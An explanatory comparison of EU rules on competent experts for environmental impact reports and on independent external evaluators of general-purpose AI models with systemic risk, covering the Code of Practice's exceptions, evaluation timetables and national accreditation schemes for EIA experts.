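# Competent experts for environmental impact reports and independent external evaluators of general-purpose AI models

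## The two rules and the people they concern

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a procedure for finding out how a construction project would affect its surroundings before a public authority decides whether to allow it. In the European Union it applies to projects likely to have significant effects on the environment because of their nature, size or location. The company or public body that wants to build, called the developer in EU law, submits a report on those effects. Since a 2014 reform, the law has required that competent experts prepare it.

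Model evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do, what it tends to do and what a user could make it do. The companies that develop the most capable models, called providers, run these tests themselves. Since 2025, providers that sign an EU Code of Practice have also committed to bringing in outside evaluators, who must be qualified and independent of the provider.

In both fields, whoever knows most about the motorway or the AI model usually also gains from its going ahead, and the supervising authority depends on that party for most of its information. Both sets of rules therefore bring qualified people into the process. The work these people do and what happens to it afterwards differ a good deal, so someone who has appointed experts for an EIA would be wrong to assume that AI evaluators fill the same role.

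### A motorway, from report to consent

The EIA procedure is based on the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), the EIA Directive for short. The European Union's *Directive 2014/52/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) added the rule on experts. A directive binds the Member States, which had until 16 May 2017 to write the 2014 changes into national law and may set stricter rules. In practice, a developer deals with a national statute that must meet the Directive's minimum requirements.

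Suppose a company wants to build a motorway that needs an EIA. The company can start by asking the competent authority (the public body the Member State has designated to run the procedure) what the report should cover and in how much detail. Practitioners call this step scoping. It is optional under the Directive, though a Member State may make the authority's opinion compulsory. The authority consults other bodies with environmental or local responsibilities before it answers, and the company must then base its report on the answer.

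The EIA report describes the project, its likely significant effects and the measures that would avoid, reduce or offset them. For a motorway, this might include the route and junctions, noise in nearby villages, run-off into streams, and crossings for animals whose habitat the road would divide. The report must also describe the reasonable alternatives that the developer studied, give the main reasons for its choice, and include a summary for readers without technical training. Its subjects include human health, biodiversity, soil, water, air, climate, cultural heritage and landscape, how these affect one another, and the project's own vulnerability to major accidents and disasters. One person could probably not write all of this competently, and the Directive refers to experts in the plural.

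The authority then informs the public electronically and by notices or similar means, and the public has at least 30 days to comment on the report. Authorities with environmental responsibilities also give their opinions, and a neighbouring state joins the consultation if the effects could cross its border.

The competent authority then examines the report and everything received through the consultation, and reaches what the Directive calls a reasoned conclusion on the project's significant effects. That conclusion goes into the decision on development consent, the permission to build. If the authority grants consent, its decision must contain the environmental conditions and, where appropriate, arrangements for monitoring. If it refuses, it must state the main reasons. Either way, it publishes the decision and explains how it dealt with the comments.

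The Directive defines an EIA as the whole process, including the consultation and the authority's conclusion, although people often use "the EIA" to mean just the report. The authority has to take the findings into account but is not bound by them. The Directive sets no level of harm at which the authority must refuse a motorway, so the authority can still give consent after a thorough report that finds serious harm.

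### What Article 5(3) requires

Article 5(3) of the amended European Union directive imposes three duties whose stated purpose is to make the report complete and of good quality.

Point (a) requires the developer to ensure that the report "is prepared by competent experts". The Directive does not define the phrase. Under Recital 33 of the amending European Union directive, experts involved in preparing such reports should be "qualified and competent". But a recital explains the purpose of a law and creates no duty by itself, and the word "qualified" does not appear in the article. Point (a) also does not require the experts to come from outside the developer's organisation. On the wording alone, a motorway company could have its own competent ecologist write the chapter on wildlife.

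Under point (b), the competent authority must ensure that it "has, or has access as necessary to, sufficient expertise" to examine the report. An authority with no hydrologist on its staff can borrow or hire one. Recital 33 ties this expertise to the field of the project, so general familiarity with planning procedure would presumably not be enough to examine a report on a motorway through a wetland.

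Point (c) requires the authority to ask the developer for supplementary information where necessary. The authority may ask only about matters listed in the Directive's Annex IV that are directly relevant to the reasoned conclusion.

The duties reinforce each other. If the developer chooses experts badly, a competent examiner should notice the gaps in their report and can ask the developer for the missing information. The examiner needs enough expertise to recognize those gaps, which is why the same paragraph covers both the authority's expertise and the experts' competence.

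### General-purpose AI models with systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do many different kinds of task, and other companies build it into their products. The EU's AI Act, a regulation that binds companies directly, puts some duties on every provider of such a model and further duties on providers whose models carry systemic risk. Systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Commission's examples, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

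Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* describes two ways a model can enter this class. It may have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer). The European Commission may also designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The experts who drafted the relevant part of the Code of Practice worked on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, but they warned that the computing threshold could soon capture hundreds of models.

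Article 55(1) of the Act contains the additional duties. According to a summary by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must evaluate their models to identify and mitigate systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure digitally and physically. CSET calls the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should do this. CSET's summary of the four duties does not mention independent external evaluators. The commitment to use them comes from the Code, which providers may decline to sign, so it carries less legal weight than the requirement for competent experts, which is binding EU law.

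The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, covers models with systemic risk. A provider that signs the Code (a signatory) identifies its model's systemic risks, tests and analyses them, and compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk it set in advance. It must complete this whole process at least once before release. Its own staff do part of the testing, and independent external evaluators also test the model unless an exception applies. "Independent external" roughly means that the evaluators do not depend on the provider and that the provider does not control their conclusions.

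The provider then writes a Safety and Security Model Report, in which it must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable. The report includes any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The provider gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the time it places the model on the market.

### What signing the Code proves

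A provider that signs *and adheres to* the Code can use that adherence to show that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). CSET describes this benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume compliance. The Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) uses more modest wording, saying that providers "may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance" and that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A signature therefore shows which standard the provider has accepted, but an outsider would still need to check whether a particular evaluator was good enough and independent enough.

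Signatories can withdraw at any time. They can also leave out chapters, but they then lose the benefit for the subjects those chapters cover. The Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* shortly before enforcement began.

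A provider that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show by other adequate means that it does. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's own measures with those in the Code. The provider may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore to some extent a reference point even for companies that rejected it, and a non-signatory that used no outside evaluators should expect to explain what it did instead.

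The European Commission promised that, for the first year after the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) puts enforcement later, in 2027, for older models already on the market.

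The Commission used these powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One group of requests concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluation. The Commission has not named the recipients, but a provider choosing evaluators now has to consider that the Commission may ask about its choice.

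The fines are for breaches of the Act. A signatory that skips an outside evaluation without a valid exception has broken a commitment under the Code, but has not necessarily broken the law. It would, however, lose the easiest way to show that its testing was adequate, and would have to show this another way.

### Who does what

| | Environmental impact assessment | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk |
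|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report? | Competent experts prepare it for the developer, who submits it | The provider writes the Model Report |
| Who tests or investigates? | The experts, as part of preparing the report | The provider's own teams and, unless an exception applies, independent external evaluators |
| Who pays? | The Directive has no rule on experts' fees; the developer, who must have the report prepared, would ordinarily pay | The Code has no rule on evaluators' fees; the provider must supply access, computing power and other resources |
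| Who examines the report? | The competent authority, with comments from the public and other authorities | The AI Office |
| Who decides? | The competent authority grants or refuses consent | The provider decides whether to release the model; the Commission can intervene |

The row on writing matters most to anyone making an appointment. An EIA expert prepares the document on which the authority bases its examination, whereas an AI evaluator supplies evidence for a document in which the provider argues its own case. Evaluators who find a dangerous capability cannot block the release. The provider commits to describing in the Model Report whether and how their input informed its decision, but it could in principle report that it considered the finding and released the model anyway.

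EIA experts need only be competent, while AI evaluators must also be independent. The Directive's rule on conflicts of interest, in Article 9a, applies to the competent authority and does not mention the experts.

Neither text explains this difference, but the order of events may explain it. Before construction starts, the public can comment on a slanted EIA report and an authority can refuse consent. The AI Office ordinarily receives the Model Report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it considers the provider to be acting in good faith and has an interim report. The public is not consulted, and the provider publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. With so few checks on the provider's judgement before release, much more depends on the evaluators being free to reach an unwelcome result.

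However, under the Code the provider may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable, and it must set its criteria beforehand, which makes them harder to loosen just before a launch. But as CSET points out, providers choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The Commission can order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU, but unlike the authority in the motorway case, it does not have to give permission first.

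## When an outside evaluation is required and how long it takes

The duty to use outside evaluators is in Appendix 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote it as a general rule with two exceptions. A provider can apply it by answering four questions:

1. Has the provider signed the Safety and Security chapter? If not, Appendix 3.5 does not bind it.
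2. Has the provider identified the systemic risk in question for this model? If not, it needs no outside evaluation of that risk.
3. Is the model "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model with regard to that risk? If so, the provider can rely on its own tests.
4. Can the provider appoint a qualified independent external evaluator? If it can, it must. If it searched early and still failed, it may go ahead, but it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

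A signatory answers the last three questions separately for each risk, and again at each full risk assessment, so one outside evaluation before launch may not be enough.

### Non-signatories and small providers

Article 55(1) of the AI Act, which the European Commission reprinted in the first draft of the Code, still binds a provider that has not signed the Code. Providers must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The article does not specify who should do the testing. Recital 114, which The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes, mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A non-signatory could therefore argue that tests by its own staff are enough, though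 it would have to convince the AI Office.

The Decoder noted that the Commission can make a code of practice generally valid across the EU through an implementing act, and inferred that outside testing would then have the force of law.

Small and medium enterprises, and the somewhat larger companies the EU calls small mid-caps, can write a less detailed Model Report, but they are not exempt from Appendix 3.5 and still have to look for an evaluator. They may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources". The drafters did not specify what kind, and the wording does not entitle these companies to any.

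### At least four risks

Every signatory must treat four systemic risks as identified: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests AI models, also includes all four in every assessment. The provider must also consider additional risks, such as risks to privacy or critical infrastructure, and decide whether to identify any of them for its model.

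An evaluator with good security engineers may be qualified to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks but not its ability to help with biological weapons, so a provider may need several evaluators.

The reporting rule is looser than the duty. In its Model Report, a provider must justify the absence of outside evaluation if "no independent external evaluator was involved". Read literally, this rule would not require a justification from a provider that hired one evaluator for cyber offence and none for manipulation. But the duty applies to each risk, so anyone checking the report should look under every risk for an outside evaluation or a reason for its absence.

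### Relying on an earlier model

The Code's exception for similar models requires somewhat less than proof, although Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises it as covering a model "already proven comparably safe".

The provider first chooses a reference model. The model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, with a Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well. The Code presumes this for the provider's own models, but for another company's model, the provider would need everything necessary for a full assessment, including the parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves). There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks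 are unacceptable.

The provider then compares the new model with the reference model. The provider must not reasonably foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The new model must not score higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin of error, although the provider may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The provider must also have no reasonable grounds, including known differences between the models, to believe that the risk has materially increased. It must leave a wide enough safety margin for what it does not know, and explain the comparison in the Model Report.

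A provider that releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have tested might skip the outside evaluation for biological risk if the new version is less capable in biology. It would still need an outside evaluation for cyber offence if the new version is better at finding security flaws.

The exception has two weak points. First, a reference model released before July 2025 may never have had an outside evaluation, although few of today's leading models would score as low as one that old. Second, minor increases could add up if a provider compares each new model only with the one before it, which the text does not clearly rule out. A careful reviewer would compare the new model with the last one that outsiders tested.

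If the reference model later loses its status, for example because new evidence casts doubt on its safety, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped.

### New assessments after release

Appendix 3 applies to every full risk assessment. The provider must carry out the first before release, and another whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Samwald and colleagues' examples include further training that changes the model's capabilities, access to new tools, a serious incident, and new test methods that show the old assessment was materially inaccurate.

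Providers must also update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

In guidelines that METR quotes, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the long first phase of training) as the same model. But an upgrade that materially changes the model's capabilities requires a full assessment, just as a new model does. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before customers get the changed model. After an incident, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so.

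A provider may keep the parts of an earlier outside assessment that are still appropriate instead of repeating every test. If an update greatly improves a model's programming ability, the old evaluation of cyber offence is probably out of date. The evaluation of harmful manipulation might still hold, but the provider would have to explain why.

Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, often automated, at points they choose in advance. METR's template sets these points at each doubling of effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) and after each phase of later training. These tests do not require outside evaluators, but a worrying result can lead to a full assessment, which does require them.

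### Access for outsiders after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, requires the provider to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate access to a model, free of charge, once it is on the market. This covers the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) where available, and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Evaluators may work through an online interface, on the provider's premises or on hardware the provider supplies, or download the model if the provider has published its parameters.

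Appendix 3.5 requires the provider to ensure that an evaluation takes place, while Measure 3.5 only requires it to offer access, for which outside evaluators apply. The provider publishes its own selection criteria, which may be stricter for the less restricted version of the model, and must not retaliate against evaluators who keep to certain conditions. The exception for similarly safe or safer models also applies to Measure 3.5, but the exception for failed searches does not.

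A provider therefore cannot count a research access programme as its pre-release evaluation, and hiring a company to test the model before launch does not fulfil the duty to provide access afterwards. However, if a researcher finds a dangerous capability through this access that undermines the Model Report, the provider must carry out a new full assessment, and Appendix 3.5 applies again.

### How the drafters changed the duty

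The duty was much vaguer in the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024. Under Measure 17, signatories would enable independent experts to assess risks and safeguards "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers". Before release, they would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing", for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators. The draft listed no exceptions. The drafters instead asked readers when outside assessment would be unnecessary or counterproductive, who would count as an appropriate evaluator, and how to allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

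The second draft, dated 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), introduced the idea of skipping outside assessment for a model similar to an earlier one. Readers asked what counted as similar and objected that there were too few mature evaluators. Some also disliked seeing the AI Office named as a possible tester.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March 2025, answered many of these points. Outside assessors would evaluate every identified systemic risk before release. The draft delayed this duty until 2 November 2025 to give providers time to find assessors. It set criteria for similarity and exempted what it called safely derived models. It gave a public call open for at least two weeks as an example of how to search for assessors. The AI Office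 could recognise assessors, but providers would choose among those who qualified.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. But overall, it considered the draft's safeguards much weaker than the first draft's.

The final text of July 2025 is stricter in some places and looser in others. The drafters removed the exemption for safely derived models and the delayed start, and lengthened the example period for a public call from two weeks to 20 business days. Providers can also no longer opt to use assessors recognised by the AI Office. The third draft did not allow a "similarly safe" model to have any additional capability, but the final text lets providers disregard minor increases.

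The drafters also narrowed the external evaluators' task. In the third draft, they carried out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but in the final Code they carry out only model evaluations. These can include tests of the provider's safeguards, but the evaluators do not have to review the provider's estimate of how probable and severe the harm would be. Guidance from spring 2025 may still describe the broader task and the wrong exceptions.

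### A timetable in business days

Samwald and colleagues give a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an early search for evaluators. They also say that "at least 20 business days" is appropriate, for most risks and methods, to design, run and analyse an evaluation. Both figures are examples, not fixed minimums. If the two periods run one after the other, they take 40 business days, or eight weeks.

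A provider also has to choose an evaluator, sign a contract, arrange secure access and wait for the written results. The Code doesn't specify how long these steps take, so the table uses assumed durations. It also assumes that separate teams test all the risks at the same time. If a single team tested the four compulsory risks in turn, at 20 days each, the testing alone would take 80 days.

| Step | New evaluator | Standing evaluator | Basis |
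|---|---|---|---|
| Public call | 20 | 0 | Example in the Code |
| Selection | 5 | 0 | Assumption |
| Contract, confidentiality and access | 10 | 2 | Assumption |
| Testing and analysis | 20 | 20 | Example in the Code |
| Written report | 5 | 5 | Assumption |
| **Total business days** | **60** | **27** | |

Twelve weeks is a long time at the current pace of releases. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives 24 July 2026 as the date for that Anthropic model, and Reuters reported the launch of its successor on 22 September in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). There are 60 calendar days between the two dates, with only 41 full business days in between if one ignores public holidays. The call and the testing alone would have taken up 40 of them. On the full timetable, a call for evaluators of Opus 5.5 would have had to open on 30 June, more than three weeks before Opus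 5 came out. (This is only an exercise with the calendar. Anthropic may have arranged its testing quite differently.)

A provider can do much of this work while it is still training the model. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, so it should know well before release that it will need evaluators. Only the last two steps, which take 25 business days in the table, need a model close to its final form. If the provider changes the model after testing begins, it must judge whether the results still apply.

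A provider saves more time with a standing evaluator, one with whom it has already agreed terms for a series of models. A provider that already has a qualified, independent evaluator does not need to hold a public call, which is only an example of how to search. With two days to agree the details of each job, the work takes 27 business days. For a release on 22 September, it could have begun on 14 August, three weeks after Opus 5. The provider would need such an arrangement for each risk, on terms that do not make the evaluator financially dependent on the provider.

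If a provider released a model on 22 September, the Model Report would be due that day. The deadline would move to 13 October if the provider could use the full extension of 15 business days and supplied an interim report first.

The provider cannot use this extension to test late, because it must complete the full assessment before release. The interim report must also explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to proceed. At most, the provider could postpone the evaluators' five days of writing until after the launch, if the evaluators had already told the provider what they found. For an updated Model Report, the normal deadline is five business days after the provider approves the update internally, and the same extension is available.

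### Why a motorway company has to wait

The EIA rule is much simpler because Article 5(3)(a), which requires competent experts, has no exception for a motorway that resembles an earlier one or for a shortage of experts. If the route crosses a bat habitat and every suitable ecologist is busy until next year, the company must wait or find the expertise elsewhere. It cannot submit a report by unqualified people with a note about the added uncertainty.

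The motorway company has one advantage in that it can use competent experts from its own staff, while an AI provider must look for outside evaluators even if its own testers are excellent. But if the provider's search fails, it can still release the model on schedule as long as it finds the risks acceptable, whereas the motorway company cannot get consent until competent experts have prepared its report.

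## How the competence of EIA experts is established

The EIA Directive contains no test for who counts as a competent expert, so this depends on the country. In the United Kingdom, the developer submits the report with a statement of its experts' background. In Poland, the lead author signs a declaration of competence and risks prosecution if it is false. The Czech government said in 2013 that it had authorised individuals to write EIA reports since 1992.

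The European Commission originally wanted every Member State to make some use of accreditation, meaning formal recognition by an outside body. Most of the governments that commented opposed this, and the European Parliament removed the word "accredited" from the text.

### The Commission's plan for accredited experts

In 2010 the Commission consulted the public on reforming the Directive and received 1,365 replies. Its impact assessment found that the existing law had no provisions to ensure the quality of the information in EIA reports. To address this, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) would have required either the developer to have "accredited and technically competent experts" prepare the report, or the competent authority to have such experts or a committee of national experts verify it. A motorway company could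 therefore have used unaccredited authors if accredited experts checked their work afterwards.

The Commission's proposal did not define competence. It would have left qualifications, licensing and grounds for disqualification to the Member States, so accreditation might have meant passing an examination in one country and being entered on a list in another. Under the proposal's one rule against conflicts of interest, experts who had helped the authority decide what a report should cover could not prepare that report for the developer.

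### Why most governments objected

Before environment ministers discussed the proposal in March 2013, nine governments answered in writing whether accreditation was necessary to ensure good reports. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), a note dated 20 March, collects their answers. Only the Czech government was clearly in favour, and Slovakia had no serious objections. Both countries already had accredited or authorised experts, so the proposal would probably have changed little for them. Germany, Cyprus, Latvia, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and the United Kingdom opposed a compulsory system, though Poland could accept a voluntary one.

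Several Member States doubted that the benefits of accreditation would justify the burden. Latvia expected disproportionate administrative work for authorities and experts. Finland argued that formally competent people already wrote almost all EIA reports, so accreditation would raise developers' costs without necessarily improving anything. The United Kingdom pointed out that a scheme would have to cover a wide range of technical disciplines, and that an expert struck off in one Member State might keep working in another. It also worried about large developers and authorities that rely on their own staff.

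The governments also described what they relied on instead. In Germany, developers used their own specialists or hired planning offices with expertise in particular fields, and the authorities had qualified staff to examine the reports. The Netherlands considered independence more important than accreditation and had an independent committee review completed reports. Poland relied partly on the market, because people who wrote poor reports would lose clients when authorities sent their work back for correction.

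Finland's argument is weaker than it looks, because formally competent people can write bad reports, and the Commission's impact assessment was about the quality of reports, not their writers' diplomas. But this also counts against accreditation, since a scheme that mostly checks diplomas would not improve those reports. The Polish argument only works if authorities reject poor reports. Developers want consent to build, so if an authority accepts thin reports, they will hire whoever writes them most cheaply.

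### From "accredited" to "competent"

Parliament debated the proposal on 8 October 2013. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), a second note dated 29 October, summarises the speeches. Commissioner Hedegaard defended accreditation as a way to improve reports and make the process more credible to the public. Cristina Gutiérrez-Cortines, speaking for the centre-right EPP group, said that replacing "accredited experts" with "competent experts" was one of her group's key amendments.

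The EPP won the vote the next day, but the text that the European Parliament (2013) adopted was in some ways stricter than the Commission's. It would have required competent experts to prepare the report and other competent experts, or a national committee, to verify it, whereas the Commission had asked for only one of the two. The authority would have had to publish the verifiers' names. A new recital, also from the EPP, called for the people who check reports to be totally independent of both the developer and the authority. Member States would still have had to settle the details of qualifications, experience and licensing.

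Little of this survived the negotiations with the Council. The final Directive kept Parliament's requirement that "competent experts" prepare the report, but replaced outside verification with a duty on the authority to have, or have access to, enough expertise. It also dropped the publication of experts' names, the rule against using the same experts on both sides, and the instruction to Member States to settle the details. According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, Parliament approved the Directive by 528 votes to 35, with 15 abstentions, and it entered into force on 15 May 2014.

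The only trace of the argument about qualifications in the European Union directive is the word "qualified" in Recital 33. The recital does not mention a degree, a licence, a period of experience or independence. Member States may still require accreditation but do not have to.

In *Are Polish EIA Experts Still "Competent"?*, Haładyj (2020) calls the final clause "very lenient" and explains it as a compromise with governments such as Denmark's, which had opposed accreditation and certification. She adds that the Commission gives Member States no guidelines on who should assess an expert's qualifications, or on what terms.

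### What national rules ask for

Haładyj, a Polish law professor, sorts the possible national requirements into four groups. A state can require a degree in a relevant field, accreditation by a public body or an independent certification agency, professional standing (such as work experience, a clean criminal record or liability insurance), or independence from the developer. The table shows how four countries have used the first three. Poland appears three times because it repeatedly changed its requirements. The Czech and Slovak entries follow the two governments' descriptions from 2013.

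| Country and period | Who may prepare the report | Evidence of competence |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic (2013) | Authorised persons, a status dating from 1992 | State authorisation |
| Slovakia (2013) | No explicit requirement for an accredited author | Accredited experts serve as a quality check |
| Poland, from 1998 until abolition in 2000 | Experts licensed by the environment ministry | Degree, experience, earlier studies and an examination |
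| Poland, 2000–2016 | Anyone | None; the author only had to give a name |
| Poland, 2019 rules | A lead author with a degree in a listed science, or any degree plus experience | Signed declaration under criminal liability |
| United Kingdom, since 2017 | "Competent experts", undefined | Developer's statement of their expertise or qualifications |

Haładyj reports that Denmark created an EIA training centre at the Danish Centre for Environmental Assessment. She describes this as part of a wider approach in which countries use handbooks and continuing education instead of accreditation and control.

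### The British statement of expertise

The United Kingdom wrote the Directive's clause on competent experts into its planning regulations in 2017, before it left the EU. *Helping our members working in EIA prove competence* (2018), a discussion paper from the Institution of Environmental Sciences, quotes these regulations. They repeat the Directive's rule for the environmental statement, the British name for the EIA report, and also require the developer to supply a statement "outlining the relevant expertise or qualifications of such experts".

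There is no minimum for either. Because of the word "or", a developer could rely on a bat specialist's twenty years of survey work even if she has no degree in ecology. The word "relevant" is a stricter requirement, since a doctorate in soil chemistry would not help much with a chapter on noise. The developer only has to outline the expert's background, not attach certificates, although an authority with doubts could presumably ask for them.

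The government left the judgement of competence to the authority that decides the planning application, usually the local council. Professional bodies then tried to give their members more definite criteria. In its guidance, the IES treats the relevance of a person's experience to the project as the key component of competence. It also expects broad knowledge across disciplines and continuing training. These expectations apply to the people in charge of each function, and less experienced colleagues may work on the assessment with senior staff as mentors.

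In May 2024 the Institute of Environmental Management and Assessment (IEMA), a larger British professional body, published an advice note on competent experts for one subject only, human health (IEMA 2024). The note's criteria for some of the roles in health impact assessment are voluntary and do not bind a council. IEMA also argued that qualified and experienced professionals should do this work even where the law does not require it, for example in a health assessment that is not part of an EIA. Criteria for a single subject are easier to apply than a general definition, because they can refer to the training and methods of one profession.

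For the motorway, a useful statement would name the person who led each chapter of the report and describe comparable work that person has done. A general line about the consultancy's long experience in infrastructure would probably satisfy a lenient reader of the regulations, but a planning officer could not tell from it whether the author of the wildlife chapter has ever surveyed bats along a road.

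### Poland's licences, and what replaced them

A 1980 act allowed Polish authorities to ask for an expert opinion on a project's environmental effects, which only institutions and individuals on a ministerial list could write. By 1993 the law called these people licensed experts. A 1998 order set out in detail how to become one.

Applicants needed a university degree, at least five years of experience in their field and at least five completed environmental studies. Five years in a senior public post reviewing such documents also counted. Applicants then had to pass a written and an oral examination before a commission of specialists on applying their knowledge and the law in practice. Those who failed had to wait two years before trying again. Successful candidates received a licence in one of four areas: water law, nature protection, the effects of zoning plans, or EIA reports. They could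 lose it for careless work or for work that ignored current technical knowledge.

The licence also made an expert's report count as expert evidence, and parties to the proceedings could challenge the expert. The authority could reject all or part of the report. Haładyj also describes the system's defects. Experts stayed on the list indefinitely, did not have to keep their knowledge up to date, and had no professional body of their own to examine complaints or defend them.

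Poland abolished its licensing system in November 2000. For the next sixteen years the developer was responsible for the report's content and could choose any author or write the report itself. When the 2014 Directive required a change, the General Directorate for Environmental Protection drafted a new accreditation system. Applicants would have had to pass an examination, show three years of documented experience and five earlier documents, declare that they had no relevant criminal convictions, and pay a fee. Accreditation would have expired after five years, and renewing it would have meant repeating the whole procedure, which would have fixed one of the main faults of the old licence.

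The legislator chose something much lighter, which took effect on 1 January 2017. The rules apply to the report's author or, if a team writes it, to the team's leader, who can qualify in either of two ways:

- a university degree in one of the listed sciences, which include chemistry, biology, earth sciences, environmental engineering and forestry;
- a degree in any subject, together with five years in teams that prepare environmental reports or participation in at least five such reports.

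An amendment of July 2019 cut the five years to three, and Haładyj notes that the legislator gave no reason. The lead author only has to sign a declaration acknowledging criminal liability for false statements, and does not have to produce a diploma or a list of reports.

A chemistry graduate who has never worked on an EIA could therefore lead the motorway report, as could a law graduate with three years' experience in a relevant team. The statute sets no conditions for the other members, so the person who writes the chapter on bats may have no formal qualification. Haładyj concludes that Poland has lowered its requirements so far that they conflict with the spirit of the Directive. A conflict with its wording would be harder to prove, because Article 5(3)(a) sets no minimum level of competence.

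Developers can ask for more evidence of competence than the statute requires. Haładyj notes that anyone hiring a consultant may request copies of the documents behind the declaration, and she recommends this especially to public bodies writing tender specifications. A client could also ask for evidence of earlier contracts of a certain value, reports for public authorities, studies in the relevant field, or liability insurance. For a public motorway company, tender requirements may be a more effective test of competence than the statutory ones.

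Checking an author's earlier reports is harder than it should be. Polish authorities must send information about their assessments to a national database, but Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that only one in ten of the local bodies it audited in 2015 did so properly and in full. The audit covered assessments of plans and programmes, not individual projects, but Haładyj thinks it revealed a general tendency.

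### Whether accreditation improves reports

The best test of accreditation would compare the quality of reports by accredited and unaccredited authors on similar projects. None of the nine governments that wrote to the Council in 2013 offered such a comparison. The Czech Republic called accreditation very appropriate for ensuring quality, and Germany acknowledged that some countries had had good experience with it. Latvia and Finland predicted little or no improvement, and none of the four governments gave figures.

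Poland licensed EIA experts until 2000, had no requirements for them until 2016 and had weak ones afterwards. Haładyj believes that the years without requirements harmed the quality of EIA procedures, and she blames the belief that competition would remove incompetent consultants. Her study is a legal history that relies on statutes, court rulings and the views of other lawyers, and it does not score reports from the three periods. Even with such scores, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the licence, because Poland replaced the rest of its EIA law at about the same time.

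Relying on guidance instead also has a problem, because practitioners may not know it. Haładyj cites research she did with Tokarczyk-Dorociak and other colleagues, which found that Polish EIA practitioners knew very little about the official guidelines and manuals. If that is typical, publishing another handbook would do little to improve the quality of reports.

A developer or an authority should treat a licence as evidence that a person once met certain conditions. How useful that evidence is depends on the conditions. The Polish licence of 1998 required an examination and could be withdrawn, so it was probably better evidence of competence than the declaration is now. Even so, a licence granted in 1998 would have been weak evidence of what its holder knew ten years later.

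### The argument over a definition

The Polish lawyer Jerzy Sommer argued against detailed requirements in 1998, while the licences were still in force. As Haładyj summarises him, someone with a construction licence can endanger the public directly, whereas an EIA expert only gives an opinion, which an authority reviews together with all the other evidence. Sommer also thought that the necessary knowledge depends on the project. Because an EIA draws on many sciences, he wanted teams to write the reports. He suggested that if the state did license experts, it should vary their powers according to what each of them knew.

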